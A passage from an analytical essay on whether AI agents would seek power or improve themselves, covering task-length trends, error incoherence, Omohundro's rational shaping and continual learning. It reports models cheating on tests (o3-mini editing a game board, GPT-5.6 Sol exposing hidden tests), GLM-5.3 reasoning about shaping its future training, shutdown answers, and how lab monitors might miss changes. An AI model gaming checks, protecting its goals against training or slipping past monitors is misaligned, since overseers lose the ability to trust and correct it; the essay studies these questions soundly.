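| Since 2024, original tasks | 109 days | 10 times |
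| Since 2024, revised tasks | 89 days | 17 times |

Changing the choice of tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. Errors in the human times seem to affect the trend less. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for such errors in several ways, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. But a systematic error as large as the differences between the people METR timed would multiply or divide the task lengths themselves by 2.3.

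The same proportional increase in the length of tasks AIs can do can reflect different gains in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks. Tasks that take a person two minutes were almost as hard for the AIs as tasks that take 30 minutes. Going from three-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore a much smaller improvement than going from 30-minute to five-hour tasks.

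The largest disagreement concerns ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares an extrapolation of METR's results with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. According to the extrapolation, AI would complete 26.7-hour tasks 80% of the time in September 2026. Naam calculates that this task length is 133 times OpenAI's own estimate and 177 times Google's, which implies estimates of about 12 and 9 minutes.

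Differences in measurement could explain much of this gap. METR's earlier tasks had clear instructions and automatic scoring, and the people it timed had no background knowledge of the project, so they took longer than an experienced employee would. METR has found that models do worse on messier tasks and when people judge the work as a whole.

Persuading investors or officials is messy in the same way, because no program can score each step and the people involved react to what the model does. METR's figures probably overstate the length of the plans a model could carry out in such work. They are a better guide for plans to break into computers, because hacking is closer to the tasks METR uses.

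### Whether failures are systematic or erratic

A model that fails at a long task may be pursuing the wrong goal, or it may have lost its way. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to find out which kind of failure becomes more common as models think longer and grow larger. In most of their tests, they gave a model the same task at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts:

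$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}\qquad\qquad\text{incoherence}=\frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}$$

Bias is high if the model makes the same mistake every time, and variance is high if its answers keep changing. Incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance.

The experiments covered Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3 models of several sizes. The tasks included science questions, repairs to real software and questions about AI safety. Failures were more incoherent on questions where models reasoned for longer. This was partly because those questions were harder, but even on the same question, attempts with longer than usual reasoning were considerably more incoherent than shorter ones, although about equally accurate.

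But when the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. The two results are compatible, because a model may reason for an unusually long time when it is already stuck. Similarly, a student who spends far longer than usual on an exam question is often in trouble, but giving the whole class more time wouldn't necessarily make their answers worse. The result for larger budgets is the better guide to the effect of more computing power, and it suggests that extra thinking makes failures slightly less erratic.

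Combining several attempts helped more. With o4-mini, averaging the probabilities from $E$ separate attempts cut the variance to about $1/E$ and left the bias unchanged. An agent could do this while choosing a plan, but it often couldn't undo an action and try again.

Larger Qwen3 models were more accurate than smaller ones. Their failures became less incoherent on easy questions, while on the hardest they stayed as incoherent or became more so, though that trend was noisy. This doesn't mean that the larger models behaved more randomly overall, as these invented figures show:

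| | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 25% |
| Larger model | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 58% |

The larger model has less bias and less variance than the smaller one, but its bias has fallen further, so variance makes up a larger share of its remaining error. It could therefore carry out a plan for gaining power more reliably than the smaller model, despite being more "incoherent".

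High bias isn't good evidence of a wrong goal either. METR reports that on tasks of roughly 90 minutes to three hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed tasks, only about 17% of its error would come from variance and the rest from bias. The simplest explanation for the tasks it always failed is that it didn't know how to do them.

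Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate an optimiser, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance. The researchers took this to mean that the networks learned the right objective faster than they learned to stay on course. They expect that advanced AIs will more often cause accidents through unpredictable mistakes than consistently pursue a wrong goal.

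This is reasonable evidence about imitators, but weaker evidence about brain-like agents. The networks copied the optimiser's steps without checking whether each step had reduced the value being minimised. An agent that judged its own results could notice it was drifting and correct itself.

The researchers make an exception for rewards that don't match what developers want. They worry that the consistent error caused by such rewards will come to dominate as models improve. They believe their own tasks had no serious mismatch of this kind.

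Their study also suggests another way to read Sonnet 4's answers about shutdown. On one question about being disconnected, the model responded differently almost every time. The fall in its average from 60% to 47% on questions with two options could therefore mean either that it had a stronger wish to survive or that its answers were becoming more random.

### Models that find a way to cheat

When a model cheats on a test, it provides evidence about the strategies it can find and use. In *Winning at All Cost* (2025), o3-mini played a simple three-in-a-row computer game. In some runs it wrote that it would change the stored board so that it already had two marks in a row, then complete the line. In another response, it proposed changing the game's code so that a full board counted as a win for its side. Some of these responses came from conditions that the study labels "creative" and "evil".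 Those responses show that the model could find the strategy, but they are weak evidence of whether it would use it without encouragement from the prompt.

METR's June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gives stronger evidence (METR, 2026). On its software tasks, METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a method the task forbids. It detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model hid code in its early submissions to reveal the tests it would later have to pass. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

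In METR's examples, the model carried out the strategy. It took steps whose only use was to make later success easier, as the agent in the MONA experiment did when it blocked a camera to earn more reward. But a set of hidden tests helps with only one task, whereas power would help with many. The examples are therefore good evidence that a model can find and use unintended routes to a goal, but weaker evidence that it would seek influence or resources in general.

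METR points out that the rate of cheating may also depend partly on how testers write the instructions. Any measured rate includes only the cheating that testers notice. Cheating also makes task length harder to measure, because METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR treated the attempts that involved cheating.

These results are compatible with the finding that failures become more erratic. Hägele and colleagues studied tasks where they believed the score matched what people wanted, whereas a model that cheats has found a way to score well without doing what people wanted. Such a model may be very consistent, since the same trick can work every time.

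### Reasoning about later versions of itself

Bostrom lists keeping one's final goals unchanged among the things that would be useful to almost any agent. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, October 2026) describes something close to this. While reviewing standard tests for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, Højmark and Newman noticed that GLM-5.3 occasionally wrote about how its present actions might shape future models. It considered, for example, that training might reinforce a bad action and make similar actions more likely later, and it took this into account when deciding what to do. The researchers hadn't tried to produce this reasoning, and the tasks didn't mention training or future models.

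This goes further than Sonnet 4's statements about shutdown, because nobody raised the subject and the thought affected the model's decision. The thought also concerned results beyond the task, which a model with a very short time horizon would have no reason to consider. In the examples Højmark and Newman found, however, GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted. Højmark and Newman didn't show that its choices had changed any later model, or that it would protect its goals against its developers' wishes.

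A model with bad goals could behave well during training so that training leaves those goals unchanged, then pursue them afterwards. To do this, it would have to understand how its actions affect its training. GLM-5.3, a current model, can consider those effects without being prompted.

Højmark and Newman's best guess is that the habit grew during reinforcement learning, out of elaborate reasoning about how to earn reward. If they are right, the finding is more relevant to brain-like agents than most of these experiments are, because such an agent would also learn from reward which thoughts are worth having. GLM-5.3 could still have picked up the idea of protecting its goals in pretraining, since people have written a lot about AIs that try to do this.

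Researchers could test this guess by comparing versions of a model saved at different points in training. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a way to measure which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more common. If the reasoning were rare after pretraining and became steadily more frequent as the model earned more reward, imitation alone would not explain it well.

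## Whether self-improvement would remove the limits

Self-improvement means that an agent changes its own methods, hardware or successors to make them more capable. GLM-5.3 considered how its actions might affect later models, but it wasn't trying to improve them. Self-improvement could remove an agent's habits or widen its search, whereas extra computing power only makes the existing design run faster. But an agent with these limits may never think of removing them.

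### The best design for each amount of computation

In a 2012 book chapter, Omohundro asked what a sensible designer would build with a fixed amount of computing power. Full rationality usually takes too much computation. If an agent has $s$ possible sensations and $a$ possible actions at each of $N$ steps, computing the best action directly takes on the order of $N s^N a^N$ calculations. With two sensations and two actions, that is about 10 million calculations for ten steps and 22 trillion for twenty.

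Omohundro therefore imagines a fully rational "shaper" who picks the best agent that the computing budget allows. He calls the result a "rationally shaped" system. The agent has a limited number of internal states. A rule $T$ gives its next state from its current state and what it senses, and a rule $A$ gives its action in each state. For every pair of rules within the budget, the shaper works out how probable each possible history would be if the agent followed them. The shaper then chooses the pair with the highest expected utility:

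$$\arg\max_{(A,T)\in C}\;\sum_{S_1,\dots,S_N}U(S_1,\dots,S_N)\,P\big(S_1,\dots,S_N\mid A(x_1),\dots,A(x_N)\big)$$

$C$ is the set of designs within the budget, $S_t$ is what the agent senses at step $t$, and $x_t$ is its internal state. The utility $U$ and the probabilities $P$ belong to the shaper. As the budget grows, the best design changes:

| Design | How the agent acts | When a shaper would choose it |
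|---|---|---|
| Constant action | Always does the same thing | Reward lies at the left end of a line and punishment at the right, so the agent can always go left |
| Stimulus-response | Looks up an action for what it senses | Reward lies in the middle of a grid, and the agent can sense which way the middle is |
| Simple learning | Adjusts its choices from experience | Two levers have unknown payoffs, so the agent tries both and then keeps to the better one |
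| Deliberation | Builds models of the world and reasons with them | The agent might face any of many complex worlds and can't store the right actions for all of them |
| Reasoning about reasoning | Models and improves parts of its own thinking | The agent will last long enough to repay the effort |
| Self-improvement | Models all of its own behaviour and can redesign itself completely | The budget is larger still |
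| Full rationality | Always works out the best action | Computation no longer limits the choice |

Habits belong near the top of this table, and planning first appears with deliberation. Each simple design is fully rational in some environment, so an agent may stay habitual because further thought wouldn't benefit it in its surroundings. Omohundro uses this to explain why animals with tiny brains persist. Where life is simple enough, a bigger brain wouldn't be worth the resources it needs.

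Omohundro (2013) goes further in *Autonomous systems will be approximately rational*, arguing that weaker systems may not be able to act fully on their motives at first, but "will be driven" to gain resources and improve themselves until they can. He therefore wants developers to make sure that autonomous systems have no harmful motives, even while the systems are too weak to act on them.

The table alone doesn't support this, because it compares the designs a shaper would choose at different budgets and doesn't show that one design would turn into another. Omohundro expects an agent to upgrade itself because a more efficient method takes resources to adopt only once, but its benefits continue. That is a good reason for an agent that can examine its own methods and compare them with others, but an agent that only looks up responses can't do this.

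### An agent too limited to look for improvements

Seeking self-improvement is itself an instrumental strategy, and Bostrom includes better reasoning and technology in his list of such strategies. An agent too habitual or short-sighted to see the use of money may therefore also fail to see the use of becoming smarter.

Each limit could prevent the agent from starting to improve itself. Out of habit, it may answer the next request instead of reviewing how it answers requests. If it searches narrowly, it may never consider changing its own code. If it is impatient, an upgrade may take too long to be worthwhile. Suppose an agent has a discount factor of 0.99 per day and must stop earning while it works on an upgrade that will raise its income by 10%. Upgrading is worth 0.81 times as much as continuing to earn at the current rate if the upgrade takes 30 days, and 1.05 times as much if it takes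 five.

Even a limited agent can improve itself a lot through small upgrades. Twenty of those five-day upgrades in a row would multiply its income by 6.7. Each one pays for itself, so an agent that looked only one upgrade ahead would still make all twenty if it noticed each opportunity. The limits prevent self-improvement more reliably when the first step is a long, expensive project that brings no benefit until the end.

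### When developers do the improving

An agent doesn't have to seek improvement if somebody else provides it. Developers try to make AI plan better and finish longer tasks because customers will pay for this, whatever the AI's goals are. These developers fill the role of Omohundro's shaper, and AI does a growing share of their work.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) estimates how much of the company's AI research and development its model Claude does. Claude led about 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). AI at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but Claude did none of it fully autonomously. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and messages. Claude investigated how people and AI carried them out,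 and a separate Claude model rated how automated they were. Claude could be overrating its own contribution, though a constant bias would affect the 26% figure more than the increase since February.

More work by AI doesn't necessarily mean faster progress. The best outside evidence on this is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and believed that AI's help explained much of the difference. Outsiders can't check this thoroughly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

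In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. But in an interview published on 29 November, its head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called "recursive self-improvement" a major factor in the quality and release pace of the new Gemini 4 models. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that AI systems now help design models, tune their settings, generate training data and find faults in their successors. Kavukcuoglu did not claim that this process runs by itself.

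Both accounts could be right, since AI's help may have kept the pace of progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed. People also use "recursive self-improvement" in different ways. Kavukcuoglu meant AI that helps build its successors, while IT之家 explains it as AI that develops the next generation entirely on its own.

Researchers also have to choose what to try next, and a narrow search can limit those choices. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal experiment on such choices at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% of the time in April 2026. If this trend continues, people will contribute less of the judgement that guides research.

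An AI could help remove these limits without wanting to become more capable. For example, a model that cares only about finishing today's experiment could help build a successor that plans years ahead. So even if limited agents might not seek to improve themselves, that offers little protection while developers are trying to improve them.

But developers have no reason to remove every limit. Habits save computation, and Omohundro himself expects an efficient system to store the results of common calculations for immediate use. Developers would mainly want to remove habits that make an AI worse at its job. They would also want it to search widely enough to find good solutions, and to care about results for as long as its projects last. A five-year horizon might be enough for almost all of those projects.

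They might lengthen that horizon without meaning to. Kaplan (2026) argues in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. Anthropic, where Kaplan is chief science officer, already relies on machines for most of this oversight. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's monitoring system blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion agent actions in August. Another system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and people review roughly the 50 most urgent. Monitors that look for dangerous actions could easily miss a change that made the next model a little more patient, because the change might look like ordinary good engineering.

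### How improvement can become a habit

An agent could also improve itself without knowing why this is useful. If reward has often followed soon after the agent bought faster hardware or wrote itself better instructions, these actions would gain cached value, as money does, and the agent would keep doing them. Evolution is an example of a process without foresight that produced creatures with some, and Omohundro remarks that a shaper can be simpler than what it shapes.

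A habit of this kind would mostly lead the agent to repeat what it already does. It might keep buying hardware for years but never redesign the way it plans, because it has never been rewarded for doing so. One of its routine upgrades could still improve its planning by accident.

Competition could also remove limits. One commenter on *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* describes learning as a form of self-modification and points out that if more successful AIs also make more copies of themselves, the result is natural selection. No individual AI would have to plan this. Omohundro notes that in biology, competitors can exploit irrational behaviour, but the behaviour can persist until such a competitor exists. A wasteful habit might therefore last a long time in an AI that has no rivals.

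### What one afternoon of planning could change

An agent that acts almost entirely from habit may still plan occasionally, and a single plan can have lasting effects. While planning, for example, the agent might notice that it makes large decisions too quickly and add a rule to its own program that requires it to compare five alternatives before each one. If the program enforces the rule, the agent will plan before every large decision from then on, even if it never thinks about the rule again.

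People can't edit themselves like this. Under the value-free habit rule, an established habit has a strength close to 1, which falls by a fixed fraction each time the person does something else. To bring it below one half, the person must act differently seven times in a row if the learning rate is 0.1, or 69 times if it is 0.01. Each time, they have to remember their resolution before they act out of habit.

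A brain-like AI might be able to change its habits only through practice, in which case one afternoon of planning will probably achieve little. But if it can edit its own code or standing instructions, it could lose a habit almost at once. An agent that could write instructions for a successor would get a similar effect, even if its own habits stayed the same.

### Whether an agent would want to lose its habits

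An agent that could remove its habits would not necessarily choose to. But Millidge notes that many people say they want less of their behaviour to come from instinct and habit and more from explicit planning. They seem to want to be more coherent. If a brain-like agent had similar wishes and could edit itself, it might make itself a more consistent planner, and so a better power-seeker.

Byrnes explains the wish differently. He borrows an example from the writer Scott Alexander, in which a person finds it rewarding to think about studying Swahili but unpleasant to study it, and so intends to study but doesn't. Byrnes suggests that people's ordinary desires come from hundreds of sources, such as hunger and laziness, while their desires *about* their desires come largely from the drive for social status. Because desires of the second kind have mostly one source, they are simpler and more consistent.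 Millidge accepts that status matters but doubts that it directly explains almost everything people do.

If Byrnes is right, the human wish for coherence is weak evidence about AI, because programmers might not give an AI any drive for status. The AI could still have a practical reason to drop a habit that reduced its reward. The Swahili example also suggests that a brain-like agent might like the thought of improving itself and then avoid the work. Avoidance would be less of an obstacle if the work were just changing a line of code.

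An agent has less reason to remove its impatience. If it always discounts at the same rate, it will judge any proposed change by that rate, so a more patient successor would seem to give up too much today for the sake of next year. But an agent that is more impatient about short delays than long ones, as people often are, can foresee making choices it now disapproves of, so it has a reason to make its future self more patient. Self-improvement could therefore lengthen this agent's horizon while leaving a consistently impatient agent's unchanged.

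Bostrom and Omohundro expect an agent to protect its final goals while it changes everything else. Omohundro calls the utility function a system's most precious component and warns that self-modification puts it at particular risk. An agent that couldn't tell whether a redesign would alter its goals might therefore refuse it and keep its limits for longer.

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that rationality requires an agent to protect its goals. The usual argument for this requirement is that keeping a goal is a means to achieving it, because it makes success more likely. But Southan and colleagues point out that an agent that gives up a goal doesn't thereby fail to take a necessary means to any goal it still has. If a chess-playing AI decides to care only about draughts, it no longer has a goal that requires it to play chess. Whether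 it had good reason to change is a question about which ends to choose, and the theory of instrumental convergence is about choosing means.

The natural objection is that the AI makes the decision while it still cares about chess, and can foresee that much less chess will follow. Whether this stops it depends on how it values the future. One commenter on *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* expects AIs to judge future situations by the values they have now. The alternative is to judge each situation by the values they will have when it arrives:

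$$\text{present values: }\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t V_{t_0}(s_t)\Big]\qquad\qquad\text{values at the time: }\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t V_t(s_t)\Big]$$

Here $s_t$ is the situation at time $t$, $V_t$ is how the agent values situations at that time, and $t_0$ is the present. Suppose the AI gets 1 unit of value a day from chess and could change itself to get 2 units a day from draughts instead. It should refuse if it judges the change by its present values, which give draughts no worth, but accept if it judges by the values it would have later.

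The commenter thinks developers will probably build agents that use their present values, because people are roughly like this and nobody has a good plan for building very useful AIs that aren't. Another participant suspects that the dispute is mostly about the word "goal". Whatever the right word is, this participant fears AIs that care about something the way Gandhi cared about avoiding murder. Someone who cared like that would refuse a pill that made them want to kill.

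The philosophical point that rationality alone doesn't make an agent keep its goals seems sound, so an AI might change its goals along with its habits. But that doesn't make a change of goals likely for an agent whose values already cover what happens afterward. A brain-like agent is hard to predict here because its goals are learned values and it may also value some of its habits. For example, a person who is honest without thinking about it may not want to become someone who calculates the benefits of each lie.

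### What survives a very long period of learning

In a thought experiment about self-improvement without outside help, Byrnes imagines language models sealed in a box, inventing new sciences over thousands of years. His argument starts with where they would store their discoveries.

Brain-like agents could write down what they learn and leave their own networks unchanged, which would also preserve whatever character their early training gave them. Byrnes thinks this would fail. He imagines people who lived a century before anyone developed linear algebra, a branch of mathematics with dozens of connected concepts. Each person works on it for an hour, leaves notes for the next and never returns. However good the notes are, nobody has time to learn the concepts well enough to add to them. Byrnes thinks language models struggle similarly with large bodies of new ideas that exist only in the text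 in front of them.

The models would therefore have to keep updating their networks. If they learned whatever seemed right to them, they would also learn their own mistakes, become more confident in them and build on them. Byrnes expects this to make them "dumber not smarter". He argues that any test that kept out the mistakes would amount to an objective, and that after enough learning the models would pursue it ruthlessly.

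*The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, July 2026) introduced a test based on a complex board game, and the results suggested that AI struggles to learn from experience, an early part of self-improvement. This fits Byrnes's doubts about existing language models, although the test came out before Gemini 4. The results are weak evidence about brain-like agents, which Byrnes expects to keep learning as they work.

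Some commenters on *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* accept that the models would need to keep learning but doubt that this would make them ruthless. Developers could keep training the models to behave well throughout the process ("character training"), and the models could check new lessons against their existing values, as people do. One commenter thinks it more than 50% likely that these measures would keep AIs "nice", but is less confident about superintelligence. Another objection is that people learn a great deal from being surprised, which is neither imitation nor the pursuit of a goal.

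To calculate what continued character training would change, suppose that all of a model's early training supports good character and that each later round of learning adds as much material as the early training did.

| Later rounds | Character material if it stops after early training | Character material if it makes up 5% of each later round |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10% | 14.5% |
| 99 | 1% | 6.0% |
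| 999 | 0.1% | 5.1% |

Without further character training, its share shrinks towards zero, as Byrnes expects. With it, the share never falls below 5%. Whether 5% is enough depends on what the rest of the material teaches. Suppose a number $h$ between 0 and 1 measures the model's honesty. Each lesson in honesty moves $h$ a small fraction of the way towards 1, and each successful lie moves it the same fraction of the way towards 0. If a share $c$ of the lessons teach honesty and a share $l$ reward lying, $h$ settles around

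$$h=\frac{c}{c+l}$$

With $c$ at 5%, honesty settles at 0.83 if 1% of lessons reward lying, but at 0.20 if 20% do. AIs that prove theorems for a reliable proof checker would rarely gain by lying. AIs that run competing companies might often gain by lying, and would need much more character training to stay honest.

Byrnes's strongest question for the optimists is where this training would come from once the box is closed. People's inborn social instincts shape what they learn throughout life, and learning can't easily rewrite those instincts. The AIs in the box would have to judge their own behaviour, and if their standards had slipped, they might approve of worse behaviour. Developers who keep the box open can judge the behaviour themselves, as long as they can still understand what the AIs are doing.

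A long period of learning could also gradually remove limits that a model picked up from people. A model might never consider theft because the people it learned from seldom did. If it then spent centuries learning from its own successes, that default would last only if theft never helped it succeed or if some part of its training kept teaching it not to steal.
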